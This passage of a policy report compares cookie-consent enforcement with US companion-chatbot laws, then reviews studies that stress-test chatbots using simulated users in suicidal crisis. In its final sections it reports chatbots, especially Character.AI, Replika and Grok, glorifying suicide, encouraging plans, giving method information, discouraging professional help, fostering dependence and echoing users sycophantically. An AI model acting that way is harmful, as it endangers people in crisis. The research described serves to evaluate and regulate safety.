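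Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea also require consent before tracking, but popular sites tracked visitors there more than visitors in Germany or Spain. Among popular South Korean sites, 76% connected to at least one tracker and fewer than 2% displayed a banner. This suggests that a consent rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. However, these countries differ from Germany in other ways, perhaps including how much advertisers will pay to reach their residents. Yu and colleagues, whose research Google funded, claim only a correlation.

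The comparison could also understate the effect of EU law. About 28% of the sites showed a banner in all ten countries, which suggests that some companies apply European rules everywhere. If those companies also reduced their tracking everywhere, comparing countries would miss part of the law's effect.

These results can be reconciled with the high rate of violations because the studies measured different things. Bouhoula and colleagues recorded whether a site set tracking cookies without consent, while Yu and colleagues counted how many trackers it contacted. A site that cuts its trackers from twelve to four still breaks the law if those four need consent and don't have it. The 2021 review came out before regulators imposed some of their best-known fines over banners. It also drew on studies that compared tracking before and after 2018, and worldwide changes in advertising over that period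 could have hidden the law's effect. On balance, the European rules have probably reduced tracking of people who haven't consented, at least on large international sites and in countries with active regulators.

The benefit is smaller for people who click "accept". In a sample of 36 sites, German visitors who ignored the banner triggered 48.5% fewer tracker connections than those who accepted. If the same ratio held for all 420 sites, accepting would raise the German average from 4.2 connections to about 8.2.

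From this we can roughly estimate how much a reject button reduces tracking. In the 2020 experiment, 55% of people consented when the first page had a reject button and 77% when it didn't. If refusing limits tracking as much as ignoring the banner does, the average visitor would trigger about 6.4 connections with the button and 7.2 without it. Hiding the button would therefore increase tracking by about 14%. Adding the button would not reduce tracking on a site that ignores refusals.

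### What regulators punished and what changed

On 31 December 2021, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google and Facebook for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. According to Klonick, the fines were €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. Dimova and colleagues report that Google then redesigned its banner across the EU, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

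Other French websites seem to have followed. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more of them had a reject button by March 2022, and another 22% by September. They saw no similar increase after the CNIL published recommendations in 2020, or after its grace period for complying ended in March 2021. Only 81 French sites had a banner throughout the study, and one of the researchers works for the CNIL. Even so, the timing is good evidence that the fines led sites to add reject buttons when advice alone had not.

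Complaints from campaigners may have had a similar effect. In May 2021, the privacy group noyb wrote to the owners of about 500 websites that used OneTrust, one of the largest consent platforms, before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. Among all the OneTrust sites that Dimova and colleagues followed, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

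Regulators have also fined companies for the tracking itself. The CNIL fined Amazon €35 million, partly for processing personal data without prior notice. Spain's regulator fined the car maker SEAT for setting cookies without consent and for failing to stop when users withdrew consent. Finding such violations requires testing what the website does, while a missing button is visible to anyone.

Evidence from comparisons between countries appears to conflict on whether enforcement works. Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that reject buttons were more common where regulators had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where they had published guidance (0.62). In their 2025 study, Nouwens and colleagues found that the choice of consent platform explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance, guidance explained 0.8%, and fines had no statistically significant effect.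 They warn that this doesn't prove fines are useless, partly because no complete record of fines exists.

The two findings on guidance are compatible because one study compared countries and the other compared individual websites. Every website in a country faces the same national guidance, so guidance can't explain why one French site complies and another doesn't. In the 2025 study, national compliance rates had a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, or a variance of about 0.0035 (0.059²). Compliance is a yes-or-no outcome that averages 15%, so its total variance among websites is about 0.13 (0.15 × 0.85). Differences between countries therefore account for only about 2.7% of the variation among websites.

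Guidance explains 0.8 of those 2.7 percentage points, or about 30% of the variation between countries. The equivalent figure in the study by Dimova and colleagues is about 38% (0.62 squared). This calculation is rough, but it suggests the two studies found effects of a similar size. Neither shows that guidance caused the difference, since countries that care more about privacy may both publish more guidance and have more careful website owners.

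The effect of fines is harder to detect because it can cross borders. Google's redesign after the French decision applied throughout the EU. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases or guidelines of its own, yet 43% of its sites had a reject button in 2024, slightly more than in France. If a French fine also leads Slovak websites to improve, comparing the two countries will understate its effect.

### Three explanations for the gap

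Violations may persist partly because companies rarely get caught. In the 2025 study, about 144,000 banners failed the minimal test. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cookie cases in a database of national decisions, or about one for every 500 failing banners. The textbook formula for fines divides the harm by the chance of detection, so at one in 500, €100 of harm would need a fine of about €50,000. The ratio is only illustrative, because the database is incomplete and many cases concerned other websites. Fines can also be lower if punishing some companies leads others to make the same changes, as apparently happened in France.

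More enforcement of the same kind would probably produce more reject buttons. It would do less to stop sites from ignoring them, unless regulators also ran tests like those of Bouhoula and colleagues. These tests aren't expensive, since the crawler ran on a single consumer-grade computer and checked 300 websites an hour.

Klonick thinks the problem lies in what the rules regulate. In Klonick's view, banners train people to click without reading, and advertisers have moved on to techniques such as recognising a device by its technical characteristics. Banners also let governments point to something visible and say they have dealt with privacy, which reduces the pressure for better laws. Klonick therefore wants to abolish banners rather than improve them.

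Part of this argument is convincing. People do ignore or dismiss banners when they can, and a better-designed banner can't stop a site from disregarding their choice. But the ePrivacy Directive covers any storing or reading of information on a person's device, including many of the newer techniques, so the narrow focus on cookies comes largely from how companies and regulators have applied it. The lower number of trackers in Germany and Spain also suggests that the consent rules have some effect on tracking itself. The claim that banners block better laws is hard to test, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them.

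In September 2025, the European Commission announced a review of its cookie rules. Its Digital Omnibus, still a proposal in June 2026 according to Dimova and colleagues, would create a legal basis for browsers and similar software to send consent signals automatically. People could then set their preference once instead of answering every website, which would leave vendors less room for manipulative designs.

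Five US states, including California, already recognise a browser signal for opting out. California reached a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over failures to opt users out properly, including when their browsers sent the signal. Websites can ignore a signal just as they can ignore a reject button, so regulators would still have to check whether websites honour it.

The third explanation is that website owners accept whatever their vendor gives them. In the 2025 study, the share of banners that passed ranged from 4% for the vendor Osano to 65% for Shopify, an online-shop platform with a built-in banner. Three vendors supplied 37% of the banners that came from a consent platform. A regulator that persuaded these three to change their defaults could improve thousands of websites without pursuing each owner.

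However, website owners choose their vendors, and those who care about compliance may pick stricter tools. The 17.8% figure may also be too high because the analysis appears to have included websites without banners. These sites have no vendor and can't pass the test, so including them would inflate the measured link between vendors and compliance.

Dimova and colleagues give vendors less credit for the improvement over time. Sites that built their own banners improved at about the same time as those that bought them, and no major vendor ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. The two studies may again be about different things, since vendors' defaults could account for much of the difference between websites in a given year, and pressure on website owners for the general improvement since 2018.

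Judgments about vendors also depend on the test. Dimova and colleagues found a reject button somewhere in the banner, on any page, on 55% of sites using Cookiebot. Nouwens and colleagues reported that only 17% of banners from Usercentrics, which had bought Cookiebot, passed their stricter test. A regulator would consider this vendor one of the better ones if it counted reject buttons, but not if it looked at how prominent they were.

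### What carries over to chatbots

Companies fixed the fault that regulators could see, which is the closest parallel to AI. If state attorneys general check only whether a chatbot displays a helpline number, more chatbots will probably display one, and the largest companies may well have the most polished notices. The cookie evidence gives little reason to expect the chatbots' replies to improve as quickly. It doesn't support the stronger fear that visible duties make conduct worse, since the law seems to have reduced tracking, or at least not increased it.

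Vendors could matter too. A small chatbot company may rent its model from one supplier and its crisis detector from another, and leave the default settings unchanged. If many companies do this, a poor default threshold could cause the same missed warnings in dozens of products. Regulators would then achieve more by testing the supplier's detector than by inspecting each company's protocol. They would also have to check that each company runs every conversation in its product through the detector.

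The financial incentives of websites and chatbot companies are less similar. A website that honours a refusal usually loses advertising revenue, so it gains if the reject button is hidden or doesn't work. A chatbot company loses almost nothing by showing a helpline number, so it has little reason to sabotage the notice. It has more to lose from safeguards that make people use the product less, such as ending long conversations or discouraging emotional dependence. The cookie evidence is most relevant to those safeguards.

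A cookie banner also asks people to make a choice, which the website can influence through its design. A crisis notice only offers help, so there is no consent to manipulate. But false alarms from crisis detectors could also make the notice appear so often that people stop paying attention to it, as they have with cookie banners.

European law forbids tracking without consent, so it regulates what websites do as well as what they display. Even so, websites improved their banners more reliably than they honored users' choices. A chatbot law that requires only a notice or a written protocol gives companies even less reason to change how the system behaves.

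Legislators can go beyond requiring visible notices, though. New York banned a list of harmful chatbot features for minors less than a year after its crisis-protocol rule took effect, even though Klonick's concern that banners crowd out better laws would apply equally to helpline notices.

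## What the companion-chatbot laws require and punish

New York and California both forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. New York's protocol must detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user writes. California's must also keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. A chatbot that shows a helpline number and then helps the user write a goodbye letter might comply in New York, but its operator would struggle to argue that it had the protocol California requires.

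Still, both states punish companies for lacking a protocol, and neither limits how often a protocol may fail. Later laws differ more, and Connecticut's depends on what a chatbot is capable of.

### New York's daily fine

According to the text in AGORA, New York's law covers only systems that do all three of the following: remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator might escape the law by removing any one of these features, such as by stopping its chatbot from asking how the user feels. The law also exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could therefore claim an exemption even if many people confide in the assistant.

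A covered chatbot must state that it isn't human at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. Anyone can check this by using the chatbot and timing the notices. The crisis protocol is harder to inspect because operators don't have to publish it. The attorney general could send alarming messages to see whether a helpline number appears, but would need the company's documents to learn what else the protocol does.

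Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what is "reasonable" beyond a crisis referral. A user who wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared may not meet the legal meaning of "expression". If so, an operator can legally ignore the indirect messages that word lists miss.

The fine of up to $15,000 a day doesn't grow with the number of users. A full year at the maximum comes to about 55 cents a user for a company with 10 million users and about $548 a user for one with 10,000. That could ruin a start-up but would be a minor expense for a large company. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation. Since the violation is offering the chatbot without an adequate protocol, a court could presumably order a company to suspend the service until it fixes the protocol,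 which would be a greater threat to a large company than the fine.

### California's first law, clause by clause

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", which is a broader definition than New York's. Business groups complained that an early version would burden general-purpose models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This table lists the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and how far an outsider can check them:

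| Duty | What the operator must do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was | Whether the notice appears |
| Crisis protocol | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to help | Whether a test message triggers a referral; finding the failure rate takes many conversations |
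| Publication | Put details of the protocol on its website | Whether the page exists |
| Known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content | The disclosure and reminders; the other measures only by testing |
| Annual report, from July 2027 | Report the number of crisis referrals and describe its protocols | Whether the report exists, but not whether the count is right |
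| Measurement | Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts | Nothing, unless the operator discloses its method |
| Suitability warning | Say that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Whether the warning appears |

The only number in the annual report is how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous year. It doesn't show how many people in danger the operator missed or whether the chatbot's replies were safe. The March 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have shown something about the chatbot's conduct, although the operator would still have done the counting.

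The report may include only the items listed in the law, so California's Office of Suicide Prevention can't use it to ask how many cases a company missed. The office will post the data online. A high count of notices could embarrass a company even if it came from a sensitive detector, so a company worried about bad press would have a reason to show fewer of them.

The duty to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" might rule out a bare keyword filter. On a broad reading, the duty applies whenever a chatbot checks whether a user is suicidal, which it must do before it can refer anyone to help. The operator would then need evidence that its method works, and an untested word list would break the law. On a narrow reading, the duty covers only the annual report, because it appears in the section on reporting, and the operator could use any filter to trigger referrals.

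The narrow reading fits the clause's position but gives the clause almost no effect, because the report contains a count of notices and no measure of suicidal thoughts. Courts generally avoid readings that make a clause pointless, so they seem somewhat more likely to adopt the broad reading. Even the broad reading might not eliminate word lists, because the law doesn't define "evidence-based". A company could test its list on labelled messages, find that it catches 40% of crises and argue that it now has evidence, though an injured user's lawyer would reply that the evidence shows the method is bad.

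Tobey and colleagues credit only Hawaii with requiring evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but California's law uses the same wording. The Oregon Legislature went further by requiring evidence-based methods for *detecting* suicidal input, a requirement that is hard to read narrowly.

Users enforce California's SB 243 by suing over injuries that a violation caused. If they win, they can recover at least $1,000 in damages, plus lawyers' fees. The minimum matters more for smaller injuries, where a lawsuit might otherwise cost more than it could win. In a case about a death, actual damages would be far above $1,000.

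SB 243 doesn't define a single violation. Suppose a chatbot never shows break reminders, and a teenager uses it for seven hours straight every day for 30 days. If each of the two missing reminders a day is a violation, the minimum damages are $60,000. If the whole failure is one violation, they are $1,000. Either way, the teenager must show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which would be difficult.

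Legislators also have a constitutional reason to prefer notices. According to the California Legislature's analysis, laws that regulate speech by its content usually face the strictest test in court, while commercial disclosure rules face a much easier one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the protocol duty would fail the strict test because it was too vague about what counts as an adequate protocol. The group also objected to a proposed ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging people to use the chatbot more. The final law doesn't include that ban, though the constitutional objection may not be the reason. The group opposed the warning about minors too, so notices could also be challenged.

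### California's second law

In September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards users under 18 with much more detailed ones but keeps the crisis protocol for users of all ages. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide in 2025 followed conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

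SB 243 protected minors only if the operator knew they were minors, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation, an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess its risks to them. The assessment must summarise any test results for each kind of harm the law covers and explain the methods. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. The operator must also take steps that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. These rules make companies examine how their chatbots behave, which SB 243 mostly doesn't, but they set no pass mark and don't require companies to publish the results.

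An earlier draft would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. Legislators dropped both provisions. They had similarly removed outside audits from SB 243. In both cases, the changes made the bill easier to comply with and gave outsiders less power to challenge how the chatbot behaves.

Even so, parts of Adam's Law deal directly with how chatbots behave. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct towards children, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern. A tester posing as a child could look for all of these.

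The law also addresses long conversations, where safeguards may weaken. By default, children can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default for children under 16. For older teenagers, it can be on by default only if the operator has effective controls to keep the chatbot's safety measures from degrading. The time limits are easy to check and could also reduce real harm. But each company's limit covers only its own chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's app.

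When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is weaker than Lecher's account, in which operators must alert parents. The crisis-line connection is probably easier to build, and it avoids the risk of alerting an abusive parent. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. In Burnat and Davidson's model, better evidence of harm gives a company more reason to prevent it. The record-keeping duty should have some of that effect, although a company that never learns of the harm can still delete the records.

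Independent audits begin by 2029 and repeat every two years. Auditors must describe whether the company set up policies and followed them, and what tests it ran on its safeguards. They don't have to test the chatbot themselves. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it leaves the companies most likely to be judgment-proof unaudited the longest.

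The fines can be much larger than New York's because they grow with the number of children affected. A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million, about nine times New York's maximum for a full year. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over breaches of most of the safeguards, but without SB 243's $1,000 minimum in damages.

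An operator can avoid most of these duties by excluding children, but it then has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Excluding children is likely to be the cheapest option for a company with few young users.

### How the later state laws differ

Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot will intervene further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being referred to a helpline. A company whose chatbot shows the helpline number once and then carries on as before would break this rule. An outsider could test for this with a short script, but it takes an expert to judge whether the second response follows clinical best practice.

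Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* explains that only injured users, not the attorney general, can enforce the Oregon law. A state official who used a test account to find a faulty detector therefore couldn't sue under it. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* still expects private suits to push companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". It also advises companies to check who would bear the cost of detection failures and whether their insurance covers it. If an insurer or the detector's vendor pays, the chatbot company has less reason to improve its system, unless the insurer or vendor demands better safeguards in return.

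Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. Both states require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia limits this to what is proportionate to the risk of access to sexually explicit features. When Tobey and colleagues compared the twelve states, only New York and Rhode Island lacked extra protections for minors. New York has since added its ban on unsafe features.

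The table compares five of the laws. The Colorado penalty comes from an April 2026 version of the bill published by the Colorado General Assembly.

| Law | Trigger | Standard | Penalty | Enforcer | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Missing protocol or AI notice | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address a crisis | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general | Notices; referral after an obvious message |
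| California, SB 243 | Breach that injures someone | Maintain and publish a protocol; evidence-based measurement | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured users | Notices; published protocol; referral count |
| California, Adam's Law | Breach of a duty to protect children | Documented risk assessment; reasonable measures | Up to $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child; actual damages in private suits | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Time limits; default settings; published policy |
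| Oregon | Breach that causes loss or injury | Evidence-based detection; clinical best practices | Actual damages or statutory damages of $1,000 | Injured users | Referral with a link; response to a repeated message |
| Colorado | Breach of a listed duty | "Reasonable" and "technically feasible" measures | $1,000 per violation | Attorney general | AI notice; filing of the annual report |

### Connecticut's capability test

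Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A company can't satisfy this rule with a notice or a written protocol, because it depends on what the chatbot might do.

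Taken literally, the test is extremely strict. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations with minors would do so about ten times in a million conversations, so it is clearly *capable* of doing so. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 test conversations with no failures. At VERA-MH's price of about $220 for 200 conversations, that would cost about $330,000. A large company could easily afford this, but even a perfect result wouldn't prove that the chatbot was incapable of causing harm.

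A court might soften the rule by asking whether the harm was reasonably likely. Otherwise, many companies may exclude minors, as California's governor feared when he vetoed a bill with a similar test in 2025.

The word "foreseeable" could also discourage testing. If a company runs 300,000 test conversations and finds three failures, it has written proof that it could foresee more. Without testing, it could argue that it didn't know, though a court may decide that it should have. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving some legal protection to companies that test thoroughly and fix what they find.

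### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's governor signed the state's chatbot law on May 29, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Operators must take "technically feasible measures" to keep sexual content from minors. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents criticise such wording as weak. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supports the law, disagrees, arguing that the standard depends only on what technology can do, so a company can't plead that a measure would cost too much. If courts agree, the standard is demanding. But the law also uses "reasonable measures", which lets companies bring cost back into the argument.

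Colorado's annual report could be much more useful than California's. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the attorney general can require any extra metrics needed to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of safeguards. The state could, for example, make companies run 1,000 labelled crisis messages through their detectors and report how many they catch. If a detector caught 800, its true success rate on similar messages would probably be between 77% and 83%. Because companies would still run the tests, the state would have to choose the messages itself or check the results.

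The attorney general proposed rules on August 11, 2026, partly to settle what the report must contain. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the rules would create more work for companies than the legislation suggests. An interim draft followed on October 6, and the rules were still a draft at the state's public hearing on October 26. At that stage, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Business groups wanted changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

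The draft came with a promise that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind the state. The chamber wanted at least 12 months to comply after publication of the final rules, or else a formal chance to correct violations and enforcement focused on "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance".

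That would bring Colorado close to Germany's NetzDG, with its fines for systemic failure. Companies would have less reason to flag every gloomy message, but the state would have to collect many cases to prove a violation. Colorado doesn't seem to have planned for that work. In *HB 26-1263* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the law to create only minimal work for the state.

### When penalties can begin

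During 2026, only New York, California and Hawaii could penalise anyone under these statutes. Even there, enforcers have little information. New York's attorney general receives no reports and has to look for violations. California's users can sue, but the first annual reports aren't due until July 2027.

Congress could also override state chatbot laws, and Adam's Law already provides that operators need not break federal law to comply with it. A company that expects a weaker federal rule has a reason to delay expensive changes to its model, but less reason to delay a helpline notice, which costs little to add and would probably remain useful under any federal rule.

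## How companion chatbots respond to users in crisis

No official reports are available yet, so the best evidence on how companion chatbots respond to people in crisis comes from researchers who pose as users, usually by having a language model write the user's messages.

### Eight products and 960 conversations

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* presents a test called MIRROR-Eval. Between May and July 2026, Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran it on two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general-purpose chatbots, all publicly available. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-created characters, so the researchers chose three with different styles: a best friend, a therapist and a bully. This gave them eight configurations to test.

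A language model simulated six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each person had two versions, one thinking about suicide without a plan (the *ideation* stage) and one with a plan (the *planning* stage). Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each configuration, for a total of 960 conversations.

GPT-5.4 then flagged nine kinds of harmful reply in the transcripts, including agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, presenting suicide as peaceful, discouraging professional help and giving information that could help someone carry out a plan. It also flagged seven kinds of protective reply, including referrals. A single reply could receive several flags. Liao and colleagues treat five or more flags for harm in a conversation as a sign of frequent harm.

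| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average harmful flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave at least one harmful reply in just under half of conversations, but they rarely kept giving harmful replies.

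The companion apps did worse when the user had a suicide plan. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful flags to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, encouraged the plan or gave harmful information about methods. A friendly character was no safer than a hostile one at this stage: the best friend averaged 21 flags and the bully 20.

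### Few referrals from the companion apps

The companion apps rarely gave even a crisis referral. At the ideation stage, they gave one in 5.4% of conversations (13 of 240), compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. At the planning stage, the rates were 17.9% and 96.7%.

These counts are generous because one referral anywhere in 20 turns was enough, even if it was of doubtful use. For example, Grok gave the 13-year-old persona, designed for Singapore, two crisis lines that serve the United States. In the same reply, it affirmed her wish to disappear.

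In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter interrupted the chat at turn 18, long after the user had begun describing a plan. The chatbot gave another harmful reply on the next turn, and no crisis resource ever appeared. The company evidently had software that could detect something wrong, but in this case the software only paused the conversation.

Other researchers have also found few referrals. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that chatbots rarely gave crisis contacts unless the tester asked for them. After the tester expressed suicidal thoughts, Replika suggested upgrading to a paid plan.

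Proxy compliance would instead produce replies that reliably include a helpline number but are otherwise poor. Grok fits this pattern better than Character.AI or Replika, which mostly lacked both the helpline number and the safe behaviour.

### Recognising a crisis without responding safely

Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained frequent harm. Every Grok conversation in which the user had a plan contained frequent harm. Across the four general chatbots, better recognition was weakly correlated with fewer flags for harm (−0.165).

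About 86% of the harm flags on Grok's responses fell into three categories: presenting itself as a replacement for human company, taking the place of professional care, and minimising the user's distress. Grok usually detected that the user was in danger but then encouraged them to keep relying on it, so a better detector would do little to prevent these responses.

*DistressBench* (2026) found a milder version of the problem. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 test conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one required action, such as naming the right crisis service. Most failures among the 25 models were omissions like this rather than harmful replies.

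These findings matter for laws that set a standard for detecting crises, as Oregon's does. A company could meet a demanding standard and still have a chatbot that responds badly to the crises it detects.

The drop in recognition at the planning stage may be partly due to MIRROR-Eval's stricter standard there. If a chatbot misses a single message about a suicide plan, the conversation does not count as fully recognised. Claude Sonnet 5's recognition rate, for example, fell from 100% to 77%, although it had the fewest harmful flags overall.

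### How far to trust the MIRROR-Eval results

The human experts in Liao and colleagues' study reviewed the category definitions but didn't check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly to the transcripts, so its error rate as a judge is unknown. Two of the six experts also rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", a category that accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' harmful flags at the planning stage. Without that category, the companion apps would still average about 13 flags per planning-stage conversation and the general chatbots about 4, so it can't explain the whole gap.

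An OpenAI model might also favour OpenAI's chatbot. That could have helped GPT-5.5, but it can't explain why Anthropic's Claude came first.

Two features of the method may have made the apps look worse than they are. The dataset includes only completed conversations, so it may leave out cases where an app responded to a crisis by ending the chat. The judge worked from transcripts and could also have missed a helpline pop-up outside the chat text.

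The biggest problem with using these results to judge the US laws is that the personas live in Singapore and sometimes write in Singlish, a local variety of English. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law covers companions available to New York residents. California's covers those offered to users in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A company could comply with both by showing helpline notices only to users in those states, so the 5.4% referral rate is not evidence that Character.AI or Replika broke US law.

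The study also can't show whether the laws changed anything, because the researchers didn't test the same apps before November 2025. The users were simulated, and real people may reveal less, leave sooner or ignore a harmful reply.

The results for the two teenage personas are puzzling because Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would end chats for under-18s. The researchers may have used accounts registered to adults, in which case the test did not measure the company's age checks. The results still suggest that the chatbot would do little to protect a teenager who gets past those checks.

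### Safer on suicide than on other dangers

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the two companion apps on a wider range of problems. It used nine personas with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Each persona first spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, because these apps often treat new accounts differently from established ones. The persona then went through a series of risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

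A language model judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7%. The rate for Replika varied greatly with the subject:

| Replika scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
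| Substance use after trauma | 56.2% |
| Making up for eating | 62.5% |

Replika did best when users talked about suicide, the subject that has received the most attention from legislators and journalists. We would expect this if the company had built a safeguard for explicit talk of suicide and left the model otherwise unchanged. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. Agreement that is harmless in ordinary conversation becomes dangerous when a user describes a plan to stop eating.

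Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes the same gap in general chatbots. Protections around suicide have grown, but with very little prompting, researchers could still get harmful information on subjects such as drug use from eight popular chatbots. Indirect references to suicide are another risk. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, all ten bots reacted to explicit suggestions of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's veiled statement that she planned to die.

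The true rate of harmful replies could be higher than the reported 0%. The percentages suggest about 32 replies per scenario, and a sample that small could contain no harmful replies at a true rate of up to 9%, even if the replies were independent. The replies also came from very few conversations, and the judge's labels matched human labels only 86.8% of the time.

MIRROR-Eval reports much worse results for Replika when users had suicide plans. The studies used different personas, definitions of harm and judges, and Replika may have changed between them, so comparing their results doesn't show that Replika became more dangerous.

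### When referral is good care and when it ends the matter

Few studies have used real conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns. Some came from transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and the rest from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as inner distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. They estimated how likely each product was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer which replies a system behaves as if it prefers, taking into account how conversations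 tend to continue. Overall, this method performed about as well as counting replies, so the main results probably don't depend on the technique.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, perhaps because the data pooled 112 different characters.

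GPT-4.1's behaviour also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the last. Responses that set boundaries, referred users elsewhere or challenged what they said, counted as one category, rose by about 11 points. Boundary-setting made up 55% of this rise, referral 37% and challenges 8%.

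Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. The mix of user messages stayed about the same from week to week, so a change in the kinds of distress people expressed doesn't explain it. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and may have asked fewer questions partly because it already had the answers. Participants may also have described their problems more fully as they got used to the chatbot. The study covers everyday distress as well as serious crises, so it can't show that GPT-4.1 abandoned people who were suicidal.

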